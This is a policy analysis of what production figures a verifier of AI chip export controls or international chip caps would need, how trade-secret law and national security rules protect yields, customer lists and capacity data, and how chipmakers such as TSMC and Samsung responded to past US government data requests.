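# Commercial confidentiality and the sharing of chip production data for verification

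## What would a verifier need to know about chip production?

AI accelerators are the processors that train and run large AI models. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, large data centres use thousands of them, and a handful of companies make nearly all of them, so they are an obvious target for regulation. The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and enforces those controls. Separately, several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements, none of them in force, under which states would cap production of these chips or account for every one.

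Export controls and international limits both need a verifier to check declarations about chip production. The verifier could be a government, an international agency, or an auditor acting for either. It looks for production above an agreed limit and for diversion, which is the movement of chips to a forbidden or undeclared buyer or place. To find either, it has to compare what producers declare with what they made, and many of the figures it would use are trade secrets that competitors and customers could exploit. How much verification conflicts with confidentiality depends on which figures the verifier really needs. It needs fewer than one might expect, but they include or reveal one of the figures that chipmakers guard most closely.

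### From wafer to data centre

A chip designer, such as Nvidia, orders production of its accelerators from a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry prints many copies of the design onto a silicon disc called a wafer. Each copy, once cut out, is a die. Some dies are defective, so a tester touches electrical probes to every one and records which pass. The share that work is the yield.

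Good dies then go to a packager, which assembles and tests finished chips. For an AI accelerator, the packager joins one or more processor dies (called logic dies) to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from separate memory makers. A server maker mounts the finished accelerators on boards and in racks, and a data centre operator installs them.

Few companies carry out the leading-edge steps of AI chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic dies and dominates the advanced packaging that accelerators need, while only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) add in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that most AI chips are made with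 versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

No single firm holds all the records. Contracts differ, but the usual division looks roughly like this:

| Step | Firm | Records it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | Foundry | Wafers started, finished and scrapped, by design and customer |
| Wafer test | Foundry or a specialist test company, with a copy to the chip designer | Pass or fail for every die on every wafer, and so the yield |
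| Memory production | HBM maker | Stacks made, stacks shipped, recipients |
| Packaging and final test | Packager | Dies and memory stacks received; packages passed, failed and shipped |
| Sale | Chip designer | Orders, chip serial numbers, customers, deliveries |
| Server assembly | Server maker | Accelerators received, the server each one went into, returns |
| Use | Data centre operator | Units installed, their location, failures, retirements |

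These records overlap, so a verifier can reconcile them by comparing one production stage's record of what it sent with the next stage's record of what it received, used or scrapped. This works best when the two stages belong to different companies, which would have to collude to falsify both records consistently. TSMC both makes and packages many accelerators, so a match between its own fabrication and packaging records for those chips proves little. The designer's and the memory makers' records then matter more.

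Internal records still have some value. For *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues asked someone with experience in hardware manufacturing how easily a company could secretly alter the design of an existing chip. The interviewee said that many people in the company would know by default, because such a change needs several layers of sign-off and leaves a paper trail. A secret production run would presumably leave a paper trail too.

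### The balance a verifier wants to close

For one type of die, over one period, the accounts should satisfy:

**good dies made = dies packaged + dies scrapped + dies in stock + dies missing**

Dies already in stock at the start of the period go on the left. "Scrapped" means good dies that somebody later broke or threw away, for instance because the package around them failed. "Missing" means dies that no other category accounts for, and the verifier wants this number close to zero. A small remainder needn't mean diversion, because people miscount and a shipment may be in transit on the last day of the quarter. How large a remainder to tolerate is a political choice as much as a technical one. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, and they leave the acceptable level of doubt to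 negotiators.

In a hypothetical example, a foundry finishes 10,000 wafers of one accelerator design. Each wafer has room for 60 dies, for a total of 600,000. At a yield of 70%, 420,000 of them work. Each accelerator uses two dies, so the working dies are enough for 210,000 accelerators.

If the verifier can count the wafers but knows only that the yield is between 60% and 80%, the number of good dies could be between 360,000 and 480,000. That is a difference of 120,000 dies, or 60,000 accelerators. Each percentage point of yield changes the output by 3,000 accelerators.

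Records from further down the chain can raise the bottom of this range but not lower the top. Suppose the packager reports 380,000 dies in working accelerators and 22,000 lost in failed packages, and another 15,000 are in storage. That accounts for 417,000 dies, so the yield was at least 69.5%. If it was 70%, then 3,000 dies are missing, and somebody should look for them. But those reports are also consistent with a yield of 80%, in which case 63,000 good dies, enough for 31,500 accelerators, went somewhere else. A foundry could hide them by logging them as failures at wafer test. The later records would still agree with one another, because the hidden dies would never appear in them.

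Perhaps no one would find 31,500 accelerators afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect only sites that draw about 10 megawatts or more, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. If each hypothetical accelerator drew as much power as an H100, four sites just below that limit could hold all of them.

Counting memory stacks provides a check on the foundry that doesn't depend on yield, because every accelerator of a given design needs a fixed number of them. If the hypothetical accelerator takes eight, then 31,500 hidden accelerators need 252,000 stacks, which come from other companies with their own sales records. A cheating foundry would have to find uncounted stacks or a memory maker willing to cheat with it. This is a good reason to monitor memory as well as logic dies, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues proposes. However, this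 would extend the disclosure to up to three more firms and their customers.

### What it must know, and what it could leave alone

The balance requires counts at every handover: wafers finished, dies passed, dies and memory stacks received, and packages shipped. The verifier also needs a way to tell accelerator dies from other dies. Scher and colleagues note that current AI chips stand out by their large memory capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, so a rough technical description may be enough, and it would be far less sensitive than a full design.

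A verifier would also need a register of chip serial numbers. With one, it could check that chips are where their owners say by inspecting a small sample. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a procedure in which inspectors pick serial numbers at random from those a site has declared, and the operator has to show them the matching chips. If 10,000 of the 210,000 accelerators in the invented example had left their declared sites, a random draw of 48 serial numbers from the whole register would include at least one missing chip about nine times in ten. But sampling covers only registered chips, so it would not detect dies that a foundry wrote off as failures and kept.

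The verifier needs proof that failed dies were scrapped. Under the draft treaty, a broken or surplus AI chip counts as a working one until the treaty's technical body has certified its destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell the parts without permission. The draft leaves the definition of "AI chips" to an annex, so it is unclear whether the rule covers dies that fail at the foundry. It would have to cover them to close the gap above. In the invented example, inspectors would watch the destruction of 180,000 failed dies.

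A verifier that can account for every die from the wafer onwards can calculate the yield, even if nobody discloses it. For example, if it counts 600,000 candidate dies and 180,000 rejects, the yield is 70%. A verifier that can't calculate the yield has left open the easiest way to cheat. A verifier could avoid learning the yield by starting its accounts when dies reach the packager, but it would then have to trust the foundry about which dies failed or rely heavily on the memory count.

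A verifier has much less need for other secrets. The balance doesn't include prices or process recipes, which are the temperatures, chemicals and machine settings a foundry uses to make working dies. Financial records can expose a false account (Baker and colleagues list financial audits among their supplementary checks), but a verifier with good physical counts can do without them. An inspector who walks through a plant to count wafers may see things the count doesn't require, but that is a problem of access rather than of what the verifier needs to know.

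Whether a verifier needs customer names depends on the rule it is checking. It doesn't need them to check a cap on total production. An export control restricts who may receive chips, so somebody has to know the recipients. Even then, the verifier might need only the final holder and location of each chip, not the distributors in between, or it might look up names only for shipments whose records don't match.

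A verifier would also need to know something about a foundry's product mix, the division of its output among chip types. The processes that make accelerators also make smartphone processors, so to be sure that a foundry isn't running undeclared accelerator wafers, a verifier has to check the other wafers too. It then learns something about how the foundry allocates capacity among its customers, some of whom may have nothing to do with AI.

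### What published proposals ask of producers

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six include some form of chip production tracking, three include inspections of fabs (fabrication plants), and two would cap production. They judge that tracking every new chip from fabrication to a monitored data centre, and halting production at any plant that can't be tracked, would be technically sufficient today. Their assessment excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, so it covers only whether a verifier could follow the chips if given access. It leaves open whether TSMC or its customers would grant that access, and the concentration of the industry doesn't settle that question.

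The inspections would have somewhat different purposes. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want inspectors to establish how many chips a plant produces. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes that they check that a plant stays under a maximum number of chips or makes only authorised designs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose on-site inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to confirm that a plant has the capacity it claims and is not producing or distributing anything without authorisation. They rate this as highly feasible within a year, assuming political will on the scale of the US response to the attacks of September 2001, but say they have low confidence in most of their estimates.

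The most detailed scheme is in an appendix to Baker's study, which offers it as an illustration rather than a policy recommendation. To catch a fab that under-reports its output, Baker suggests instruments on the chip-making machines or their power supply, monitoring of the fab's purchases, and permanent monitoring of what leaves the site. These measures would expose very different information. Inspectors examining outgoing shipments would learn roughly what a customs officer might. Purchase records would show a competitor which materials the fab uses, in what quantities and from whom. Instruments on individual machines would reveal the most about the process itself, because they would show how fast each step runs and how often it stops. Baker doesn't rank the three measures by commercial sensitivity, which a negotiator would probably want to do.

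Outside the fab, the main request is a chain of custody, a continuous record of who held which item and when. Scher and Thiergart would have firms document the transfer and storage of components along the supply chain, but leave the details of production tracking to future work. Article VI of the 2025 draft treaty goes further, with monitoring that would begin at fabrication and cover memory, logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly, then sale, transfer and installation. Production would stop at any facility where tracking was not feasible. Under Article V, states would also submit registers of their larger groups of AI chips, with type, quantity, location and serial numbers where available, and update them at least every 90 days. Baker and colleagues propose a less demanding system, in which the verifier would check the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture to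 destruction, and might exempt people who hold only a few.

How would producers' secrets fare under all this? The proposals say little about it, and what they do say mostly concerns other secrets:

- Scher and Thiergart worry about leaks when inspectors examine chip designs, and suggest a small group of experts under strong information security. Their entry on physical inspection of fabs has no matching safeguard for output figures.
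- The draft treaty protects training data against unauthorised disclosure, and its commentary mentions trade secrets by name. Article VI, on chip production, contains no such clause. It leaves its monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written.
- Baker and colleagues say that declarations of who owns AI computing hardware are less sensitive than declarations of what the owner does with it, and that confidentiality technology could protect both. This is reasonable for a data centre operator, whose most valuable secrets are its models. A foundry is in a different position, since the count and its yield are themselves the secret.
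- Harack and colleagues come closest to the problem. They warn that chip designers and foundries will be extremely protective of the secrets behind their competitive advantage. But the warning concerns inspections to confirm that security features built into chips are genuine. Counting chips is less intrusive than that, and how much less they don't say.

Wasil and colleagues list invasiveness as a limitation of on-site inspection, in terms of privacy and sovereignty. Most of this work set out to protect AI developers, whose model weights and code are very valuable, and treated the chip supply chain as the easy part because so few companies are in it. Having few companies means there are few sites to inspect, but it doesn't mean those companies would be willing to share their production data.

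### A firm's own government, or a rival's

Everything so far has treated the verifier as one kind of body. In practice it matters a great deal whose government receives the figures.

A government enforcing its own export controls deals largely with firms it can compel. Convergence Analysis, a research group that examined a possible US chip registry before the 2024 election, concluded that registering new chips would need compliance from only two or three American vendors, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market. (BIS has since imposed reporting duties on foundries and packagers as well.) The group also found that tracking later transfers between foreign companies would require a drastic expansion of US rules on foreign-made products, and it expected allies to object to the reach of American surveillance. So even this case isn't purely domestic. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, gives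 its figures to a foreign government, though a friendly one. The risks for TSMC are that the data leaks or that officials use it for some other purpose.

When rival states verify each other's compliance, production data reaches a rival by design. Scher and Thiergart say their report can be read as an answer to how the United States and China would check each other. The draft treaty has those two countries lead the coalition and explicitly supports their independent efforts to verify compliance. Beijing could then learn from TSMC's wafer counts how much computing power American companies were about to receive. Washington could use yields at a Chinese foundry to judge how well its controls on chipmaking equipment were working. These figures would be security information as well as trade secrets, so a state might refuse to release them even if the company agreed. Harack and colleagues call this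 the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that proves compliance may also make a state less secure.

A verifier from a rival state would also need to see more than a government checking its own companies. A government can often rely on a company's paperwork because it can prosecute false statements. A foreign inspector lacks that power and has to allow for the possibility that the company and its government are lying together. Matching documents from two firms in the same country would then be much weaker evidence, so the verifier would need to inspect wafers, dies and scrap directly.

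## Which production figures are secret, and what does a firm lose if they leak?

A full count of dies would show a verifier a foundry's yields, and probably part of its customer list, capacity allocation and product mix. Companies normally keep all four secret, but the damage from a leak depends heavily on who gets the figures and how old they are.

### Yields

*CHIPS Act money may not be worth the trouble* (Lee, 2023) cites an unnamed spokesperson for a chipmaker, who said that the yields companies publish are mostly ballpark figures and that the exact ones are confidential.

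A rival foundry has the most to gain from exact production figures, because they show how low it must bid to win an order. The invented accelerator from earlier has 60 dies on a wafer and a yield of 70%, which gives 42 working dies. TSMC charges about $18,500 for a wafer in the 4-nanometre process that Nvidia uses for its Blackwell accelerators, according to the *Methodology* for chip component data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. At that price, a customer pays about $440 for each working die.

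A rival that got only 30 working dies from a wafer would have to charge about $13,200 per wafer to match TSMC. If it knew only that TSMC's yield was between 60% and 80%, the matching price could be anywhere from $11,600 to $15,400. A bid at the bottom of that range would forgo $1,600 per wafer, and a bid at the top would probably lose the order. Moving a design to another foundry is expensive, so the rival would have to bid even lower to win the customer.

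A chip designer knows the yield of its own dies, but if it learned that another customer's chips had higher yields on the same process, it could ask the foundry for a discount or more help from its engineers. Investors would use yields to predict delays. Epoch AI reports that the new packaging method for Blackwell had lower yields at first, until a change to a mask (a template for printing patterns) solved the problem by late 2024. Somebody with the weekly figures could have seen the problem and the recovery before other investors.

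Yield figures for a new process go out of date quickly because engineers are still fixing faults, so a rival could probably learn little about current costs from a year-old figure. Yield figures for a mature process reveal less even when they are current. For example, Epoch AI estimates the yield of TSMC's older packaging method at 95–99%, which a competitor could have guessed.

The records behind the yield stay useful for longer, because a pattern of failures can show an engineer which production step causes trouble. In Lee's article, Hwang Cheol-seong, a materials scientist at Seoul National University, raised a similar worry that US officials could work out which technology a company uses from its cost structure. Hwang expected serious harm to South Korean memory makers if that knowledge reached Micron, their American competitor.

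### Customers, capacity and product mix

A foundry's customer list is most sensitive before a product launch. If TSMC's records leaked and showed that a cloud company had ordered its first test wafers for an accelerator, Nvidia would learn that one of its buyers was working on a substitute, perhaps a year or more before any announcement. After the launch, there is usually little left to protect. Rival foundries would gain fairly little from the list, since few companies can afford leading-edge chips and the foundries' sales teams presumably know all of them.

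A chip designer's customer list matters more for prices. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, got 79.1% of its 2024 revenue from one buyer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its separate data on chip sales gives an average price for Cambricon's main accelerator of about 46,560 yuan in 2024 and 58,760 yuan in 2025, when four new large buyers had entered the top five. Epoch AI suggests that the main 2024 buyer had negotiated a steep discount. A new buyer who knew about the discount would have asked for the same terms, so this kind of information stays valuable for about as long as the prices apply.

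A capacity allocation is worth more when capacity is scarce. CoWoS is TSMC's method of joining logic dies to memory stacks, and nearly all high-end accelerators need it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 98% of the supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. If Nvidia's bookings leaked, AMD could learn roughly how many Nvidia accelerators it would have to compete with and how much capacity it could still get. Smaller customers could find out which firms had been moved ahead of them in the queue.

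Investors would like the same numbers. Epoch AI assumes that packaging starts about eight weeks before a chip is sold, so investors could use this month's allocation to forecast next quarter's revenue, and next year's bookings to forecast further ahead. The numbers lose most of this value once the chips have shipped and the designer has published its results.

A designer's product mix shows how quickly it is moving from one generation to the next, and which chips it has failed to sell. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200 accelerators, an older model, in stock at the end of 2025. A buyer who learns of a stockpile like that can wait for a price cut.

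A foundry's product mix involves many more companies. Epoch AI estimates that the four American accelerator designers took only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025, and that Apple probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four combined. A verifier looking for hidden accelerators among those wafers could learn how many phones Apple expected to sell. Competitors and investors would want to know that before the phones went on sale.

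### What the law protects

All four kinds of figure can be trade secrets. Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, sets the minimum that member states must protect. In the text that TIPO, Taiwan's intellectual property office, publishes, information has to meet three conditions:

- People who normally deal with such information don't generally know it and can't readily get it.
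- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- Its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) for trade-secret crimes sets much the same test and expressly includes financial and business information. Taiwan's *Trade Secrets Act* (2020) covers information for use in production, sales or operations. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2022* (2022), a guide for lawyers, gives customer lists, prices, cost analyses and test data as examples of trade secrets in Taiwan.

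Under the third condition, a company that hands over figures without insisting on confidentiality may later find it hard to show that it took reasonable steps to protect them. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to object to almost any verification request, even when the figures are harmless.

TRIPS also protects secret data that companies must submit to governments, but only test data on new medicines and farm chemicals. A foundry that filed its wafer counts would depend on the general test and on national law for protection. Taiwan's act forbids government employees to disclose, without due cause, trade secrets they learn in their work, and it raises the criminal penalties by up to half for officials who deliberately misuse them. Some other law or agreement would have to bind American export-control officers and international inspectors, since they aren't Taiwanese officials.

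Foundries often can't disclose production data without a customer's consent, because the two usually sign confidentiality agreements that cover the customer's designs, forecasts and orders. An agreement may also cover the relationship itself, because knowing that a company has ordered a chip from a certain plant can reveal an unannounced product. The foundry then needs consent even to name the customer. Disclosure without consent would break the contract and might also be misappropriation, since TRIPS, US law and Taiwanese law all treat breach of a duty of secrecy as an improper practice. TSMC's general counsel cited customer trust when the US government asked for client data in 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Refuses To Disclose Clients' Data to the U.S. Govt*.

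Foundries' confidentiality agreements with customers commonly allow disclosures that the law requires. A voluntary questionnaire doesn't meet that condition, and an order from a foreign government may not either, depending on the agreement's wording. A foundry could therefore find it easier to comply with a binding export-control rule than with a voluntary request. Under an international agreement, member states would need to write the reporting duties into national law. Otherwise, each foundry would have to ask every customer for permission.

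### When the state has an interest too

Taiwan classifies the manufacturing secrets behind TSMC's 2-nanometre and 14-nanometre chips as national core key technologies, according to TaiwanPlus' *Two Ex-TSMC Employees Receive Final Prison Sentences Over Trade Secrets*. According to Chambers, the National Security Act punishes violations more severely when a trade secret has this status. For ordinary trade secrets, the maximum prison term under the Trade Secrets Act rises from five years to ten if the offender meant to use them abroad or in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau.

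South Korea also has a list of national core technologies, which includes advanced memory processes. Companies must notify the government, or in some cases get its approval, before they export listed technologies. This matters because two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean.

Both lists are about know-how, so a count of finished wafers or memory stacks probably falls outside them. It is less clear whether detailed wafer-test records do, and a cautious company would ask its government before giving them to a foreign inspector.

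Chinese law goes further by letting officials classify economic and technological information as a state secret if its release would harm national security. The Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Huawei, which designs the Ascend accelerators, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, would therefore need permission to answer questions from US export-control officials, and the Chinese government would have little reason to grant it. Permission might be easier to get under an international agreement, because the same law requires the authorities to handle foreign requests in line with the treaties China has joined.

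The Chinese industry also has reason to worry about sanctions. Shen, in *US demand for chip supply data from TSMC, Samsung, Apple, others*, describes how Washington's 2021 request alarmed industry watchers in China, who feared the data would help the United States target sanctions, even though the request didn't directly involve any Chinese company. A list of SMIC's customers and suppliers would be far more useful for targeting sanctions, and would stay useful for years.

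China evidently doesn't treat every production figure as a state secret. Cambricon, a Shanghai-listed company whose chips are made by SMIC, stated in its 2025 annual report that it had produced 127,673 units and sold 117,436.

### The TSMC leak

Insiders have taken data from chipmakers. In the best-documented recent case, Chen Li-ming, who had worked in a yield engineering unit at TSMC, joined the marketing division of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, a supplier of chipmaking machines. According to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026), Chen wanted to help the new employer sell more machines for TSMC's most advanced processes and asked former colleagues for confidential technical information, which included trade secrets about etching equipment for the 2-nanometre process.

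From August 2023, TSMC engineers opened internal files on their work laptops and Chen photographed the screens with a phone, according to HKCNA's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). Another employee, Chen Wei-chieh, had no access to the database, so he used an unsuspecting colleague's login for about a year. TSMC noticed irregularities and reported them to the authorities in July 2025, nearly two years after the copying began.

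In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six years, and two other engineers to three and two years. These were the first convictions under a 2022 law on core technologies (Bruyas, 2026, *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*). Taiwan's Supreme Court dismissed both Chens' appeals on 30 July 2026, making their sentences final (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*). An employee of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, convicted of destroying evidence, was still appealing then.

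The court also ordered Tokyo Electron Taiwan to pay TSMC NT$100 million (about $3.1 million) in compensation. At the end of 2025, TSMC made more than that in revenue from 3-nanometre wafers every hour. The payment is a poor measure of what the secrets were worth. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometre technology had reached third parties.

The borrowed login is perhaps the most worrying detail for verification, because it means a list of authorised users doesn't show who has seen a file. A verifier that kept its own copy of a foundry's records would add more users and passwords. The blogger nacicankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, adds that insiders who can photograph secrets might also be able to alter production records, which would hurt the verifier rather than the firm.

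But the engineers took process data, so the case is good evidence that people steal recipes and test results, and weaker evidence that anyone would go to prison for stealing a wafer count. The same is probably true of a newer case with an alleged link to China. James (2026) reports in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* that prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager in July 2026 for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents.

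### How much outsiders can already work out

Trade-secret law allows people to deduce a secret, since independent derivation and reverse engineering are lawful under the United States Code. Analysts have a good deal of published material to start from.

Much of this information comes from securities filings. US and international accounting standards require companies to report any customer that accounts for 10% or more of revenue, but let them leave out the name. Omitting the name doesn't always keep the customer anonymous. The buyer that accounted for 79.1% of Cambricon's revenue is widely thought to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Epoch AI points out that ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 of the roughly 25,000 accelerators Cambricon sold that year, or about 80%.

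Filings can also reveal stocks of unsold chips. When US restrictions stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down its inventory by $1.9 billion. Epoch AI divided that amount by the estimated cost of making an H20 and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range other reports had given.

TSMC publishes its wafer revenue for each process generation, so analysts can estimate the number of wafers by dividing that revenue by an estimated price. For 3-nanometre wafers in 2025, Epoch AI's quarterly estimates were 4–13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis, another research firm. But wafer prices are also confidential, so both firms could have the price wrong in the same direction and still get similar results.

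A company's own figures provide a better test. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell accelerators through October 2025, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell estimate is 460,000 accelerators, or 15%, too low. Its Hopper estimate is closer partly because Epoch AI adjusted the model's inputs. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that, after a bug was fixed, the Hopper estimate came out above Nvidia's figure, and Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total back down.

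Nvidia is the easiest company to estimate. In most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower, and Epoch AI has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon. It projected shipments of 441,000 of Google's TPU accelerators in the first quarter of 2026, with an interval from 261,000 to 628,000. It estimated that shipments had risen to roughly 800,000 by the third quarter.

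Estimates for Huawei are much worse, ranging from 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 805,000, according to SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI thinks the lower number may cover only chips that China made without foreign parts, and prefers a total of around 800,000. This fourfold gap makes it hard to tell whether export controls are working.

Analysts disagree about packaging too, because TSMC doesn't publish its capacity. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI used estimates of 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month from the market research firm TrendForce and the industry site SemiWiki. It expects 90,000 to 110,000 a month by the end of 2026. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*, cites a report that Nvidia has booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's capacity. If capacity grows steadily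 between Epoch AI's two endpoints, that booking would take up 72–91% of the year's total. DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade publication, forecast 1.3 million wafers of CoWoS and similar packaging worldwide, which would put Nvidia's share at 62–65%. Nvidia is clearly the largest customer, but these estimates vary too much for AMD to plan its own bookings from them.

Yields remain the most closely guarded figures. Epoch AI assumes that 50–85% of advanced logic dies work, depending partly on their size. It says these figures are estimates and that neither TSMC nor the chip designers have disclosed the actual yields. The range is much wider than the one that left 60,000 accelerators in doubt in the invented example.

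So rivals and investors already have a fair idea of total output, at least for Nvidia. A verifier couldn't rely on the same estimates, because even the best have a margin of error too large to reveal that a foundry had hidden 15% of its accelerators.

### Do firms exaggerate the danger?

Some of the resistance is bargaining. When the US government wanted client lists in 2021, chipmakers "managed to wiggle out through negotiation", a professor told Lee. When US officials asked subsidy applicants for yields in 2023, the professor recommended persuasion again. Nvidia gives out totals when it chooses to, and it's hard to see why a regulator shouldn't receive in confidence the kind of number that Huang has announced in public.

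There is little evidence of harm from leaked counts. The Taiwanese prosecutions are about process technology, and nobody in them lost an order because a competitor had seen an output total. Such a loss would be hard to prove, however, since a winning bidder doesn't explain how it set its price. A rival foundry does have an incentive to use a leaked yield or a list of future bookings. At $1,600 a wafer, the hypothetical order of 10,000 wafers would be worth $16 million.

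The confidentiality objection is weak for past shipments and strong for current yields on a new process, future bookings and unannounced customers. National export-control enforcement deals mostly with chips that have already shipped, so the sensitive information is the buyers' names, and the buyers may mind disclosure more than the foundry does. An international cap on production is harder to verify without harming the firm, because the verifier has to know the yield.

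Delayed reporting would reduce some of the harm from a leak. If foundries reported every 90 days, the interval that the 2025 draft treaty sets for chip registers, many of the dies in a report would already be in finished accelerators that had been sold. Investors would then have little to gain from a leak. But a rival foundry preparing a bid could still benefit from a three-month-old yield figure.

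## What have chipmakers and other exporters told governments when asked?

Governments have already asked chipmakers for many of these figures, and the companies' answers are better evidence of what they will disclose than their public objections are. Since 2021 the US Commerce Department has asked through a voluntary questionnaire, a subsidy application, and a reporting duty attached to export controls. China has made a different kind of request to foreign manufacturers that depend on its rare earths. No chipmaker has yet had to report to an international verifier, so anyone drafting an agreement has to reason from these national cases.

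### A voluntary questionnaire with a threat behind it

In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the Commerce Department published questions for companies that make, distribute or buy chips. It asked producers for their sales by type of chip and process generation, the products with the largest backlogs, their inventories and delivery times, and how they divided supply when demand exceeded capacity. It also asked for each product's three largest customers and each customer's share of that product's sales. A foundry that answered everything would have disclosed its main customers, its product mix and much of its capacity allocation.

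Answering was voluntary, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's account of the exercise. But Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that she might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require answers to industrial surveys. The United States could also have compelled foreign chipmakers with American operations to answer, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices* (Shepardson, 2022). In November Raimondo said the chief executives of the large producers, including TSMC, Samsung and SK, had all promised her full data.

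TSMC answered by the November deadline but said that its response contained no customer-specific data. South Korean news reports said that Samsung also left out customer details and grouped other figures by industry, such as cars or phones. Respondents could keep parts of their answers out of the public file by marking them confidential. TSMC still withheld its customers' names, so it didn't want even the department to have them.

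The department published its findings in January 2022, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*. It had more than 150 responses, including some from nearly every major producer, and it reported that:

- median demand for the chips that buyers had highlighted was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019;
- buyers' median inventory of the chips that were hardest to get had fallen from 40 days to less than five;
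- the worst shortages were in older products, such as microcontrollers made on processes from 40 to 250 nanometres;
- the main bottleneck was a lack of capacity to make wafers.

This told officials which kinds of chip to worry about and gave them an argument for subsidising new plants. However, the figures for demand and inventory came from chip buyers, and the only figure for plant utilisation, a rate above 90%, came from a report that the industry's trade association had already published. So the department could say a good deal about the shortage without publishing anything that a foundry had been reluctant to disclose.

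The survey's findings about the conduct of particular companies were weaker. Raimondo told reporters that it had shown no evidence of hoarding. The best place to look for a hoarder would have been a foundry's records of each customer's orders, which TSMC had withheld. A verifier looking for diversion would have the same difficulty, because a median doesn't show whether an individual buyer has too many chips.

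The department's summary praised the quantity and quality of the responses, but Raimondo said that in a few instances the department "didn't really get what we needed" and that it would go back to those companies one by one. She repeated that she had the power to compel answers, though she doesn't appear to have used it, and declined to say who had complied. The department also said it was sharing its findings with foreign governments, which may have confirmed some companies' fears, although findings are much less sensitive than the answers themselves.

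### Yields in return for subsidy

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to subsidise chip plants in the United States. In March 2023 the department published a sample spreadsheet for applicants' financial forecasts. For each type of wafer, applicants would enter the plant's capacity, the share of that capacity they expected to use, the expected yield, the first-year price and later price changes. They would also enter materials, labour and other costs. The department wanted working formulas as well as results, so that officials could change an assumption and see the effect on profits.

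Officials needed these numbers to judge how much subsidy a plant required and to set a baseline for profit-sharing. A company that received more than $150 million had to give the government part of any cash flow well above its forecast, up to 75% of its grant. Forecasting a low yield made a project appear to need more subsidy, but it also raised the chance that actual profit would beat the forecast and the government would take a share. An applicant therefore had some reason to be accurate even though nobody could check its yield. A foundry that reports to an export-control agency has no comparable reason, apart from the penalties for lying.

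South Korean companies and officials objected loudly. Park Jung-ho, then co-chief executive of SK Hynix, complained that the application was too demanding. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, said some of the conditions were unacceptable and he hoped they would be changed. Hwang Cheol-seong's fear that Korean secrets could reach Micron was especially apt because Micron was seeking money from the same programme, so officials would hold its forecasts alongside those of its Korean rivals.

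The public concessions were modest. In April 2023 the American and South Korean governments agreed to reduce the uncertainty and burden that the CHIPS Act placed on investors, but they did not announce that the questions about yields and prices would be withdrawn. The act does exempt information that applicants disclose from release under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request federal records. The exemption does not cover legal proceedings, notices to Congress or anything the company agrees to release.

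All three of the large Asian companies applied, and all three won awards:

| Company | Final award | Grant, up to | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | November 2024 | $6.6 billion | Foundry plants in Arizona |
| Samsung | December 2024 | $4.745 billion | Foundry plants in Texas |
| SK Hynix | December 2024 | $458 million | Memory packaging plant in Indiana |

The department pays the grants in instalments as projects reach agreed milestones. TSMC said it had received $1.5 billion by the end of 2024. Its grant covers about a tenth of the $65 billion it then planned to spend in Arizona, so a fairly small contribution was enough to persuade a company that had called the terms unacceptable to take part.

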